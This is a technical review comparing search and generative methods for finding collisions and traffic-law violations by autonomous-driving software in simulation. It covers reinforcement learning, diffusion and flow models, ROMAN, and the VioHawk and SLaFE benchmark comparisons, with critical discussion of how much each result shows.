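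Discounting may have added to the problem. MORLOT uses γ = 0.9, so a reward 100 steps away counts for only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of its value. The average reward for being near the other vehicle was 12.1 per step, which gives a discounted total of 12.1/(1 − 0.9) = 121 if collected forever. The reward of one million for a collision is discounted to less than 121 if the collision is 86 or more steps away, and an episode can have 2,500 steps.

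Li and colleagues correctly list MORLOT among the tools that lack deterministic guidance. But its agent also pursues an unreachable target and almost never recognises a state. These faults alone would probably make it perform badly, so its failures are weak evidence about the effect of guidance.

### The repaired agent

Giamattei and colleagues then built an agent without two of these faults. It was designed to cause only one kind of violation, hitting the vehicle ahead, and it used a deep Q-network (DQN) instead of a table. A DQN is a neural network that estimates the value of each action and can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. The new agent kept the same distance reward and actions.

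On the straight road and the right turn, the DQN agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. On the straight road, it also caused its first collision about an hour earlier on average. Q-learning with the same single target still did no better than random testing, so the gain came from the DQN agent's neural network and training method rather than from the narrower target alone.

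On the left turn, the DQN agent did significantly worse than random testing. It learned to steer the scripted vehicle back towards the ego vehicle, and the distance between them shrank during training, but collisions became rarer. In random testing, the actions mostly cancelled out, so the scripted vehicle drove straight on and hit an obstacle at the start of the curve. It often stopped with its tail in the ego vehicle's lane, where TransFuser hit it.

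The right turn has a long straight stretch before the curve. There the same steering brought the scripted vehicle into obstacles beside the road, so steering closer also caused collisions. On the straight road, the DQN agent caused more collisions than random testing but got no closer on average, which suggests that the large reward for a collision mattered more there. The distance reward thus helped on one road, harmed on another and perhaps made little difference on the third. A tester would struggle to predict this without running the experiment.

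Giamattei and colleagues suggest rewarding the estimated probability of a collision, which depends on speeds as well as distance. They also suggest giving the agent positions relative to the ego vehicle and larger actions such as "change lane". Only four of the 17 actions moved the scripted vehicle, and each had so little effect that the agent had to repeat it many times.

### Training only on dangerous moments

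Even when some episodes end in a crash, the agent may not be able to identify which actions caused it. The simple policy-gradient update credits every action in the episode. If a crash depended on a few moments out of a thousand, the update also credits hundreds of irrelevant actions, and this noise can hide the useful signal.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) remove uncritical states from the training data. They measure each state's criticality with a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within a short period, such as the next second. They then join the remaining states together, so the final reward passes back only through moments that could have affected the outcome.

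In one experiment, the agent controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning made no progress. The dense version used the same algorithm and reward but dropped 99.3% of the steps and 80.5% of all episodes, and it learned to raise the crash rate.

This is a cleaner comparison than the one between Koren and Kochenderfer's crossings, because only the selection of data differed. It shows that a sparse reward need not prevent learning if the tester can identify the dangerous moments. But selecting data can't create a reward. If no training episode ends in a crash, every remaining step has a return of zero, so the update is also zero.

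Feng and colleagues mainly aimed to measure crash rates. They trained the surrounding traffic to make dangerous moves at selected moments and corrected the count by importance sampling. On 400 metres of simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 190 million tests with ordinary traffic and about 91,000 with the trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Crashes occurred in about 3 of every 1,000 tests with the trained traffic, compared with 1.6 in every 10 million with ordinary traffic.

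When Feng and colleagues had the agents learn from their own latest behaviour, crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low, much as it was for Innes and Ramamoorthy's cross-entropy sampler. Feng's team therefore collected the training data with a fixed policy. Even 91,000 tests would take six weeks at 40 seconds each.

### Learning from missed goals

*GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reward sparse and changes what counts as success. It gives the agent both the state and a goal, such as a gap of zero metres between two vehicles. The agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, when it receives 0 and the episode ends.

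Hindsight experience replay makes this workable. If the agent aims for a gap of zero and ends up with 12 metres, it learns nothing from the attempt under the original goal. The algorithm therefore stores the attempt a second time with 12 metres as the goal, so that it counts as a success. The agent learns how to produce a gap of 12 metres, later perhaps one of 5, and can use what these have in common to reach zero.

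GOOSE also works on whole scenarios instead of single moments. It represents a scripted vehicle's path as a smooth curve with five control points. Each action shifts these points or changes their weights, and the simulator then runs the complete ten-second scenario. The goals include limits on acceleration and steering to keep the agent from causing a crash with an impossible movement.

Ransiek and colleagues tested three situations: a vehicle ahead brakes, a vehicle cuts in, or a vehicle leaves the lane and exposes a slower one. GOOSE learned all three quickly. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, failed in all three. DroQ, the algorithm GOOSE builds on, succeeded in only some training runs. Since DroQ learned from the same sparse reward, the relabelled goals probably explain most of GOOSE's advantage over it.

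Relabelling needs an outcome that varies by degree. A gap of 12 metres is a useful goal on the way to zero, but if the outcome is only whether a violation occurred, a run without one can only be relabelled with the goal "no violation". For the double yellow line, a tester could use the distance between the ego vehicle and the line. That distance might not change until the planner decides to overtake, in which case every run without an overtaking attempt would be relabelled with the same goal.

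Simulation time would also be a problem with full driving software. An episode can have 200 steps, each with its own simulation, so a single episode could take up an entire three-hour search. GOOSE used a lightweight simulator and tested a simple formula that controls only the car's speed.

### What recent work has changed

*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes sparse reward as a common problem in reinforcement learning for driving, and proposes risk fields as a source of frequent feedback. This is reward shaping with a richer measure of danger than distance, so the lesson of the left turn still applies.

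Other recent work relies less on an agent discovering dangerous behaviour by itself. *SaFeR* (2026) starts from a model of realistic driving and picks more dangerous moves that are still likely under that model. It uses reinforcement learning on stored data to estimate which situations the ego vehicle could still escape, and so avoids collisions that no driver could prevent. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) searches for dangerous initial scenes without changing how the other vehicles behave. This shortens the sequence of choices, but the difficulty is then in finding the right scene.

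Faster simulators may matter as much as better algorithms. The same paper cites GPUDrive (2025), a simulator built to run at a million frames a second. If each step took one frame, it could run all 9,765,625 sequences in the earlier example in under two minutes, without needing any intermediate reward. This helps only if the driving system being tested can also run that fast, and Apollo can't.

### What the successful searches were given

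| Search | Success | What the tester supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Deep reinforcement learning in adaptive stress testing | Easy crossing | Distance in the reward, and a start from which ordinary movements cause a crash |
| Tree search | Medium crossing | No measure of danger |
| Go-Explore | Medium and hard crossings | No measure of danger, but a simulator that repeats exactly |
| DQN agent | Two of three roads | Distance in the reward, perhaps unnecessary on the straight road |
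| Dense reinforcement learning | Highway crashes | A measure of danger to select the states |
| GOOSE | Three driving situations | Measurable goals, such as a gap between vehicles |

Tree search and Go-Explore are the clearest cases of success without prior knowledge of what makes a crossing dangerous, and they did not need deterministic guidance either. But the crossing had only one pedestrian and six numbers to set, and the tester had already put the pedestrian beside the road. Random exploration from stored points may find few violations at a junction full of vehicles when the tester can run only a few hundred slow simulations.

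All the other successes were collisions, found by searches that used some measure of how dangerous a situation was. MORLOT had no such measure for the traffic lights, and it did no better than chance on them.

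## Generators trained on recorded or simulated traffic

Reinforcement-learning agents often move scripted vehicles in ways that look nothing like human driving. Many recent generators learn from recorded traffic instead. The model receives a map and the last few seconds of every vehicle's movement, and training adjusts it until its predictions match what the vehicles did next. One opening can continue in many ways, so the model learns a probability for each possible future:

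*p*(future movements | map, past movements)

To make a scenario, the tester gives the model the opening of a scene, samples one possible future, simulates the first part of it, and feeds the new positions back to the model as the past for its next prediction. The test is closed-loop if a driving system controls the ego vehicle and the other vehicles respond to it.

Many of these models are diffusion models. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *RADE*, describe the usual training. They add random noise to recorded paths in many small steps, and train a network to estimate the noise:

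loss = ‖ε − ε̂(τₖ, *k*)‖²

Here τₖ is the recorded set of paths after *k* rounds of noise, ε is the noise, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it. To generate traffic, the model starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step until a plausible set of paths remains.

### Why imitation keeps failures rare

A generator that imitated its training data perfectly would produce each kind of event as often as the data contain it. If one recorded scene in 10,000 shows a dangerous cut-in, about one generated scene in 10,000 would too. A real model may do worse, because the loss is averaged over all scenes and doing badly on one in 10,000 hardly raises it. Song and colleagues list poor performance on under-represented data among the common limitations of generative models in this field. Showing the model the few dangerous scenes more often during training helps only until it starts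 to memorise them.

Many of the collisions that imitation models produce are probably modeling errors. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RiskFlow*, ran two such models on 100 scenes without directing them to create danger. Between 44% and 51% of the scenes contained a collision between some pair of vehicles, far more than on any real road. Small prediction errors can add up until two cars overlap, and a crash of that kind is weak evidence about the driving system.

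### Danger labels and guidance terms

One remedy is to label each training scene with its danger and let the tester choose the label. Wang and colleagues did this for a roundabout. They used the post-encroachment time (PET), which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. The smallest PET in a scene, in seconds, gives its risk:

risk = exp(−5 · max(0, PET/3.2 − 0.05))

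A gap under 0.16 seconds has a risk of 1, half a second about 0.59, and a full second about 0.27. During training they hid the label at random, so the network learned to estimate the noise both with and without it. When generating, they amplify the difference between the two estimates:

estimate = without label + ω · (with label − without label)

A larger ω gives the label more influence. The crash rate rose consistently with the risk that Wang and colleagues requested, but labels can only sort driving that is already in the data. They also replace each generated movement with the most similar of 1,024 recorded ones, which keeps the driving physically plausible but excludes any movement that nobody recorded.

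Another remedy leaves the trained model alone and adds a guidance term while it generates. RiskFlow ranks the vehicles by time to collision and picks between two and ten to control. The model proposes their acceleration and turning, and 30 small corrections then change these values to reduce

50 × distance to the nearest uncontrolled vehicle + 1 × penalty for leaving the road

summed over the controlled vehicles and all time steps. The gradient of this term gives a direction for every number, so it counts as guidance in the sense used here, though towards closeness in general and not towards a particular violation.

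Adding the distance term to a model that already had the road penalty produced a collision in only one or two more scenes out of 100, possibly because the term favours staying close throughout the path, which a car can do without hitting anything. The complete RiskFlow had fewer collisions than the same model without any guidance, whatever the number of controlled vehicles. Li, Lan and colleagues present realism as RiskFlow's main advantage.

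### From ordinary scenes to dangerous ones

In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed both the training data and the model. Their generator takes the opening of an ordinary scene and produces a dangerous continuation. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs the data from that code.

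1. They trained the VAE on ordinary and dangerous scenes together. One encoder receives the opening and everything that followed, and produces a code for each vehicle. A second encoder receives only the opening and learns which codes are likely. A decoder turns the codes into steering and acceleration.
2. They froze the VAE and trained a second network, the flow, on dangerous scenes only. For each scene they took a code *z*₀ that the opening made likely and the code *z*₁ of what actually happened. The flow *v* learned the difference between them from points *z*ₜ = *t* *z*₁ + (1 − *t*) *z*₀ on the line that joins them, with the loss ‖(*z*₁ − *z*₀) − *v*(*z*ₜ, *t*)‖².
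3. To generate a scene, they draw a code from the opening alone, move it along the flow from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1, and decode the result.

Suppose the code for the car ahead is a single number, with 0 for keeping its speed and 3 for braking hard. The flow then points from 0 towards 3, and stopping halfway, at 1.5, gives moderate braking. Real codes have many numbers, and the direction depends on the scene. In one of Gong and colleagues' highway examples, the car ahead brakes hard, and in another, a car in the next lane cuts in. The tester didn't have to choose the vehicle or the manoeuvre because the flow had learned both from the data.

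The data consisted of about 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each. Roughly half came from real driving logs, which Gong and colleagues searched for sudden cut-ins and hard braking, finding some 500 dangerous clips. They made the other half by programming one vehicle in ordinary simulated traffic to cut in or brake hard, then discarding the attempts that went wrong. None of the clips used as ground truth contained a collision, so the model learned from near misses. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) uses records of human crashes instead.

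A fifth of the real dangerous clips, about 100, were held out for testing. A near miss was counted when the time to collision with the vehicle ahead fell below three seconds. The table compares the paper's generator with two plain VAEs and with STRIVE, an older method that optimises the codes to cause a collision.

| Generator | Scenes with a near miss | Vehicles that collided |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, all scenes | 22.9% | 0.7% |
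| VAE, dangerous scenes only | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% |
| VAE with flow | 45.8% | 1.6% |

With so few test clips, the lead over the second-best generator is about 15 scenes. The flow also received a label for how dangerous the manoeuvre should be. Without it, the flow's near-miss rate was 31.9%, no better than that of a VAE trained only on dangerous scenes.

Adding simulated clips helped. A flow trained only on real dangerous clips reached 35.4%, one trained only on simulated clips reached 39.5%, and flows trained on mixtures with 40% or 60% real clips reached 58.3%. Programmed cut-ins and braking can therefore partly make up for the scarcity of dangerous events in recorded driving, at least for dangers that programmers anticipate.

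### Collisions against realism

*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a recurring trade-off in which a generator aimed only at danger can produce unrealistic driving, while strict realism requirements can make its attacks less effective. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, measured both effects on a single model in closed-loop simulation.

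CCFM's model learned ordinary driving from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded traffic. At every replanning step, CCFM scores each vehicle near the ego vehicle for four types of collision: rear-end, side, cut-in and head-on. The score depends on how close the vehicle is, how the two are positioned, and whether the lanes allow such a collision. CCFM chooses the highest-scoring pair of vehicle and collision type, then changes that vehicle's actions so that it meets the ego vehicle's planned path at the required point, angle and speed. These are hard constraints, whereas an ordinary guidance term steers the model toward a collision without requiring one.

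| Version | Scenes in which the chosen vehicle and the ego vehicle collided | Other vehicles off the road | Distance from recorded acceleration patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.2% | 2.3% | 0.77 |
| Soft guidance | 10.2% | 6.2% | 0.92 |
| Hard constraints | 46.4% | 5.4% | 0.78 |

Soft guidance raised the collision rate by two percentage points but made the traffic much less realistic. Hard constraints produced far more collisions and barely changed the acceleration patterns, but more than twice as many vehicles left the road as without guidance. The attacking vehicle also ended up 12 metres from its recorded path on average. With SAFE-SIM, a competing method that uses soft guidance, it strayed 8.1 metres and caused collisions in 25.8% of scenes.

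CCFM's rule picks a vehicle and a target for it, so it resembles VioHawk's guidance more closely than RiskFlow's term does. The experiment suggests that weak, general guidance towards danger achieves little compared with a specific plan that the program enforces. It can't show how much a direction helps on its own, because soft guidance also supplies one.

### Dangerous traffic and broken rules

A high collision rate does not measure faults in a driving system. Gong and colleagues did not test a driving system, because their model controlled every vehicle in the scene. CCFM was tested against three simple ego planners, and collisions occurred in 36.1% to 51.6% of scenes. The planner with the best collision avoidance had the lowest rate, so some of the collisions were avoidable, but Li, Liang and colleagues did not separate these from the unavoidable ones. In about half of CCFM's collisions,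 the contact was at the rear of the ego vehicle, and the other driver would often be at fault in such cases.

Some traffic violations involve no danger that these generators would detect. For example, Apollo overtook a slow car across a double yellow line. If the road is otherwise empty, the time to collision may never become short, and the scene would be labelled harmless. A generator trained on hard braking might even make this violation less likely, because the ego vehicle would have to stop before it could overtake. Parking too close to a crosswalk is another violation without detectable danger. To find such violations, a generator needs a reward based on traffic law and on runs of the driving system under test.

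### ROMAN

*ROMAN* presents a generator with such a reward and no explicit mutation rule. The paper reports that the generator made Apollo violate all 81 tested clauses of Chinese traffic law.

It represents a scenario as a sequence of short items, such as "weather+rain+0.23", which sets the rain, and "npc1+speed+3.7", which sets the speed of the first scripted vehicle. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, learns to produce these sequences. Its attention mechanism relates every item to every other, so it can learn that a combination matters, such as a slow car ahead and a fast one approaching in the oncoming lane.

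The reward begins with robustness, as in LawBreaker and ABLE, and multiplies it by a weight for each law. A language model rates how severe a violation is and how often it occurs, each from 0 to 4, using official penalty rules and a driver-training syllabus. The weight is

weight = severity × occurrence ÷ 4

and the law with the highest weighted score sets the reward for the scenario. Suppose speeding has a weight of 1 and faulty overtaking a weight of 3. A run that breaks both laws, with scores of 0.6 and 0.3, earns 0.6 for speeding and 0.9 for overtaking. The reward is 0.9, although speeding had the higher raw score. The weights therefore counter dilution by easy violations. A police officer, two developers and two test engineers reviewed them, and four different language models ranked the laws in much the same order.

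ROMAN trains against a surrogate that predicts a reward in about 0.01 seconds, while a simulation takes 86.8 seconds. The surrogate's average error was 7.35%. ROMAN's training loss works like trajectory balance, so it shares ABLE's basic approach and differs mainly in the Transformer and the weights.

### What ROMAN found

Its developers tested Apollo 8.0 in the CARLA simulator. They adapted ABLE and LawBreaker, which had used an older simulator, and gave all three tools the same laws. They used 1,024 scenarios on each of the first two junction types in the table and 512 on each of the others, and averaged the results of three repetitions.

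| Junction | Clauses missed by ABLE | Clauses missed by LawBreaker | Violations per scenario: ROMAN | ABLE | LawBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 1 | 5 | 9.86 | 9.12 | 4.90 |
| One-way roads | 3 | 9 | 8.07 | 7.23 | 3.44 |
| Two-way roads | 3 | 8 | 6.41 | 5.94 | 4.11 |
| One-way and two-way | 0 | 4 | 7.15 | 7.07 | 6.78 |

ROMAN missed none of the clauses. Each row probably covers well under 81 clauses, since LawBreaker reached less than a third of its targets in its own tests. Each row may include only clauses that at least one tool violated at that type of junction, which would make ROMAN's perfect result less impressive.

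ROMAN averaged 7.91% more violations than ABLE on two-way roads, and between 1% and 12% more on the others. These averages are weak evidence about rare violations, because a typical scenario broke six or more clauses, most of which must be easy to break.

The clauses that only ROMAN violated are more informative. They cover driving through a yellow light, giving way at unmarked junctions, entering a congested junction, weaving through queues, and overtaking. ABLE produced no overtaking violation in ten hours, or about 415 runs if it used one simulator and spent all that time on simulation.

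### How far this counts against the need for guidance

ROMAN's results are the strongest evidence so far that a generator can reach hard traffic violations without deterministic guidance. Go-Explore also did without such guidance, but it only found collisions at a simple crossing, with a formula in place of a driving system. ROMAN found violations of traffic laws in complete driving software, and its gains include overtaking, one of the manoeuvres VioHawk's rule was designed for. The comparison also weakens Liu and colleagues' view that formal languages limited LawBreaker and ABLE, because ROMAN used the same kind of formulas.

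The ROMAN paper confirms that ABLE fails on at least one important violation and attributes this to ABLE's poor modelling of interactions between vehicles. Missing guidance could also explain ABLE's failure, but it doesn't fit ROMAN's success.

The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, however. When they reduced the number of attention heads, the parallel parts that compare items in a sequence, they measured only how varied the vehicles' paths became. They did count violations when they removed the weights, and ROMAN then covered fewer of the high-priority clauses, including overtaking. So part of its success came from outside knowledge about which laws deserve effort. A plain robustness score lacks this information, though the weights don't specify which car to move.

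The training data may matter even more. ROMAN learned from 12,800 scenarios that LawBreaker had generated, with rewards computed from recorded runs. At 86.8 seconds each, those runs would take one simulator about 13 days. The reported training times of 2.3 to 4.1 hours exclude this simulation time, and *ROMAN* doesn't say whether ABLE learned from the same scenarios. LawBreaker never broke the overtaking clause in its 512 test scenarios on two-way roads, but it had 25 times as many chances in the training set. According to the formula in *ROMAN*, only laws that a run broke count towards the reward. If the program follows that formula, ROMAN may have learned to produce overtaking violations from a few that LawBreaker had already found by chance. That would still be useful, but it is easier than finding the first violation.

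ROMAN also searched for many violations at once and could count any clause broken along the way. In VioHawk's evaluation, each tool had three hours to find one named violation, enough for about 124 runs at ROMAN's simulation speed. A clause that ROMAN breaks once in 512 scenarios would count as covered in the table, but a three-hour search would find that violation only about one time in five.

Xiaodong Zhang and Jun Sun worked on both ROMAN and ABLE. They presumably know how to run ABLE properly, so a careless comparison is less likely. But they also have a new tool to promote, and no independent group was involved in the comparison. ROMAN's developers left out VioHawk because its 42 laws and its way of modelling them differ from theirs. They also acknowledge that ROMAN can't guarantee coverage of extremely rare cases.

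## Ten traffic laws: where the learned searches stalled

Li and colleagues base their claim about LawBreaker and ABLE mainly on the experiment in which each tool had three hours to produce one named violation.

Li and colleagues started with 27 Chinese and US traffic laws that Apollo 5.5 or 6.0 had broken in earlier studies. Some of these violations were reported in the LawBreaker study, and the rest came from AVChecker, a tool that analyses a driving system's code. The published evidence consisted of videos and written reports, so the team had to rebuild the scenarios by hand. After more than 50 hours, they had reproduced violations of ten laws on Apollo 7.0. For 14 laws, the published material left out necessary details, such as the exact movements of other vehicles. For the remaining three, Apollo's developers had fixed the fault. The team then searched the simulator's maps for other roads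 where Apollo would break the same ten laws, and ended up with 42 violations.

Apollo can therefore commit every violation in this test. But the 42 violations are not all independent, because seven of the ten laws appear five times each, at crossroads, T-junctions and Y-junctions, with the ego vehicle going straight or turning.

### What the seven tools reproduced

VioHawk competed with LawBreaker, ABLE and four tools designed mainly for collisions or simple traffic rules:

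- AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm to bring other road users dangerously close to the ego vehicle.
- DriveFuzz prefers scenarios in which the ego vehicle drove badly, for example by accelerating hard, and mutates them at random.
- SAMOTA, which Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) presented in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, trains surrogates on earlier runs and simulates the scenarios that they rate as most dangerous or are least certain about.
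- AutoFuzz, the tool by Zhong and colleagues, trains a neural network to predict which scenarios cause violations, selects the most promising ones, and adjusts the weaker ones among them in the direction that raises the network's confidence.

For each violation, all the tools started from the same plain scenario. AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz reproduced none of the 42. The table shows the results of the other five.

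| What the law forbids | Violations to reproduce | VioHawk | ABLE | LawBreaker | SAMOTA | AutoFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection on red | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Crossing on yellow from behind the stop line | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Affecting vehicles in the next lane when overtaking | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving over a crosswalk when another vehicle has stopped behind it | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
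| Driving on while a pedestrian is on the crosswalk (two laws) | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking on or near a crosswalk, or near a traffic light or stop sign (four laws) | 16 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **42** | **40** | **13** | **9** | **6** | **3** |

SAMOTA could attempt only one of the four overtaking violations, because its way of encoding scenarios could not represent the other three.

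VioHawk needed a mean of 15 runs and a median of 10. Of its 40 successes, 39 came within 29 runs, and the other, an overtaking violation on a straight four-lane road, took 173 runs and more than two hours. Li and colleagues attribute VioHawk's two failures to third-party software. The library that calculates drivable areas can't handle sharply curved four-lane roads, and the simulator's interface sometimes fails to set the lane a vehicle should follow at an intersection.

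ABLE's results depend heavily on which law is being tested. It reproduced all ten traffic-light violations and three of the five involving a stopped vehicle, but none of the four overtaking violations and none of the 23 involving pedestrians or parking. Its failed searches ended after 118 to 257 runs, mostly about 200. In the 23 pedestrian and parking searches, ABLE completed about 4,700 runs without violating the target law. VioHawk found 22 of these 23 violations, averaging one per 17 runs, including the runs in its failed search.

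The gap was much smaller for traffic-light violations. ABLE needed 33 runs on average, VioHawk needed 15, and LawBreaker needed 85 for the nine violations it reproduced. In one red-light search, AutoFuzz was faster than VioHawk, with 11 runs against 16.

Given these figures, a general lack of guidance is unlikely to explain all of ABLE's failures. VioHawk also averaged 15 runs on the other laws. If searching without guidance doubled the number of runs, as it did for ABLE on the traffic lights, ABLE would have needed about 30 runs to find a typical parking violation, and it had time for about 200. Even LawBreaker's pace on the traffic lights would have been fast enough. Something about the other laws must have made them much harder for ABLE and LawBreaker, but not for VioHawk.

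Violations of those laws may depend more on exactly where other vehicles are. To run a red light, the ego vehicle mainly has to reach the junction at the wrong moment, but an illegal overtaking maneuver requires other vehicles in particular places, as in Li and colleagues' double-yellow-line example. If so, guidance helps a little with simple violations and a great deal with complicated ones. But the tools may also have lacked a suitable score for these laws, and guidance might then have mattered much less.

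### Scores that mislead on green

Li and colleagues give two reasons why LawBreaker and ABLE performed poorly. One is that the tools' scores can be wrong about how close a scenario is to a violation. For the traffic-light laws, both tools base their scores mainly on the ego vehicle's speed and its distance to the stop line.

An ego vehicle five metres from the stop line and travelling at 40 km/h is about to break the law if the light is red, but is driving normally if it is green. A score based only on speed and distance is the same in both cases, so the search may use many runs mutating a harmless green-light scenario. VioHawk avoids this because its hazardous area is empty while the light is green.

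This fault probably slowed the two tools down, but it can't explain most of their failures, because it concerns the two traffic-light laws, on which ABLE succeeded every time and LawBreaker nine times out of ten. The tools' scores may have had a similar fault on other laws, such as ignoring whether a pedestrian was on the crosswalk, but Li and colleagues don't describe any such case.

### Near misses that stayed near misses

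The other reason they give is a lack of guidance. They write that LawBreaker and ABLE generated scenarios "quite close" to a violation but, without a rule for what to change, seldom turned them into actual violations.

Li and colleagues base this on manual case studies. They don't report how many searches they examined, how often near misses occurred, or how they measured closeness. Every failed search has a best attempt, and a person who already knows the target violation may easily see that attempt as a near miss.

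A rough calculation also suggests that the near misses were not very close to violations. In the earlier example with 40 adjustable numbers, a random mutation makes the one helpful change once in 80 tries. At that rate, a LawBreaker search that used 50 of its roughly 200 runs to mutate such a near miss would find a violation 47% of the time. LawBreaker ran 32 searches on the laws that did not involve traffic lights, so about 15 should have succeeded, but none did. The example's numbers are invented, and LawBreaker may have reached its near misses late or abandoned them. If neither explains the result, the scenarios were probably several correct changes away from a violation. Guidance would help even more in that case, but "quite close" would overstate how near they were.

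The diagnosis fits ABLE less well than LawBreaker. ABLE uses a GFlowNet, which builds each scenario from scratch instead of altering a near miss. Its difficulty would have to come from what the model had learned. For example, the surrogate might have given the right combination of vehicles no higher reward than thousands of others.

Li and colleagues could test this diagnosis with a fairly simple experiment in which VioHawk continues from the near misses that LawBreaker and ABLE produced. If VioHawk usually reached a violation within a few runs, while random mutation from the same scenarios did not, the missing step would be choosing what to change.

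### SLaFE's rerun

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for SLaFE, with the same ten laws, Apollo version and simulator. They left out SAMOTA and gave each tool one starting scenario per law and three hours. SLaFE itself generated four types of starting scenario, which Liu and colleagues assigned to the ten laws by category. The table shows the minutes each tool took to produce a violation, with a dash for failure.

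| What the law forbids | LawBreaker | ABLE | VioHawk | SLaFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing on red | 33.9 | 13.5 | 10.2 | 3.4 |
| Crossing on yellow from behind the line | 24.2 | 26.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Affecting the next lane when overtaking | – | – | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| Driving over a crosswalk when another vehicle has stopped behind it | – | 27.7 | – | 2.2 |
| Passing a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it | – | – | 5.4 | 3.5 |
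| Parking on a crosswalk | – | – | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| Parking within 20 feet of a crosswalk | – | – | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Parking within 30 feet of a traffic light | – | – | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| Parking within 30 feet of a stop sign | – | – | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Entering an intersection when a pedestrian is on the crosswalk on the turning side | – | – | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| **Laws broken** | **2** | **3** | **9** | **10** |

AutoFuzz broke only the red-light law, in 13 minutes, and AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz again broke none.

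SLaFE's times are not directly comparable with the others, because SLaFE works on all ten laws at once. For each law, Liu and colleagues report the time since SLaFE broke the previous one. If SLaFE breaks one law after 20 minutes and another a minute later, the second law's time is one minute, although SLaFE may have been working on it for much longer. The 1.3 minutes for parking near a traffic light therefore doesn't mean that SLaFE could produce this violation from scratch in that time.

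Total times are easier to compare. SLaFE's ten gaps add up to about 51 minutes. VioHawk spent about 81 minutes on the nine laws it broke and another three hours on the one it didn't. SLaFE was still faster, but its lead on individual laws may largely result from how Liu and colleagues divided up the time.

### The crosswalk law that VioHawk missed

VioHawk's one failure is the most surprising result. In Li and colleagues' own experiment, it had reproduced all five violations of the law about a vehicle stopped behind a crosswalk, in 8 to 16 runs each. In the rerun, it failed after three hours, while ABLE, which has no deterministic guidance, succeeded in 28 minutes.

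Bad luck can't plausibly explain this, so something in the setup must have changed. VioHawk's five successes took 58 runs in total, or about one violation per 12 runs. At that rate, the chance of 180 runs without a violation is less than one in a million.

The starting scenarios are the most likely cause. None of VioHawk's operators directly makes a vehicle stop and wait behind a crosswalk, so VioHawk largely depends on the starting scenario to include a vehicle that does. Li and colleagues' scenarios presumably included one. Liu and colleagues used four types of scenario for ten laws, and the one for this law may also have been used for several others. Without a vehicle stopped in the right place, VioHawk's score would stay at zero. Liu and colleagues attribute VioHawk's good results partly to manually designed initial scenes.

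Without shared scenarios, SLaFE failed on the same law and averaged 8.6 minutes on the other nine, compared with 9.0 for VioHawk. This small difference suggests that using a language model to interpret the laws added little speed in this test.

Two guided searches failed to find a violation of a law for which ABLE could find one. This is only one law, and ABLE had failed on two of its five violations in the original experiment. But the result contradicts the idea that guidance reliably turns near misses into violations. ABLE may have succeeded because it varies more of the scenario and could produce the stopped vehicle on its own.

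### A benchmark built by the winner

Li and colleagues chose the laws, built the 42 violations, wrote the starting scenarios and adapted all the rival tools. Even honest researchers usually know how to get the best out of their own tool and spend less time on others. *ROMAN* has the same problem, and in that study a generator without a mutation rule did well. *DriveTester* (2024), which presents a common platform for such comparisons, describes existing methods as difficult to reproduce and compare on one platform.

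SAMOTA's poor results, for example, may partly reflect that Li and colleagues had to move it to a driving system and a simulator for which it was not designed. Its developers built it for the Pylot driving system and the CARLA simulator. They decided against Apollo because it was incompatible with the latest version of CARLA and lacked a working camera perception module.

Several facts count in favour of the benchmark. The ten laws came from other teams' published violations, and Li and colleagues excluded laws because they could not reproduce the violation by hand, a criterion unrelated to VioHawk's performance. They also tested VioHawk on ten further laws for which nobody had published a violation by Apollo, and it found violations of nine, all except the duty to give way to pedestrians when turning. This shows that VioHawk can find new violations, but not that other tools would have missed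 them, since no other tool was included in that test.

Li and colleagues also published their software, so others can check it. They presented VioHawk at the ISSTA 2024 conference, where evaluators rated the software "Functional". This means the evaluators found it usable and reasonably complete, but not that they reproduced the experiment's results.

Liu and colleagues, who worked at different universities from Li and colleagues, reran the comparison with different starting scenarios, and LawBreaker, ABLE and AutoFuzz each broke exactly the same laws as before. So the pattern doesn't depend on the details of Li and colleagues' scenarios, but it may still depend on how both groups adapted the older tools. Liu and colleagues don't describe their adaptations, and if they reused Li and colleagues' versions, they would have inherited any mistakes. They also had a reason to accept the diagnosis,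 because SLaFE builds on VioHawk's idea.

### One search per violation

Neither group reports repeated trials. Each search time in the tables apparently comes from a single search, although a tool's time can vary by chance from one search to the next. ABLE's results varied widely on the yellow-light law, where it needed between 23 and 34 runs at four of the junctions and 100 at the fifth. Small differences between tools, such as SLaFE's half-minute lead over VioHawk on overtaking, therefore mean little.

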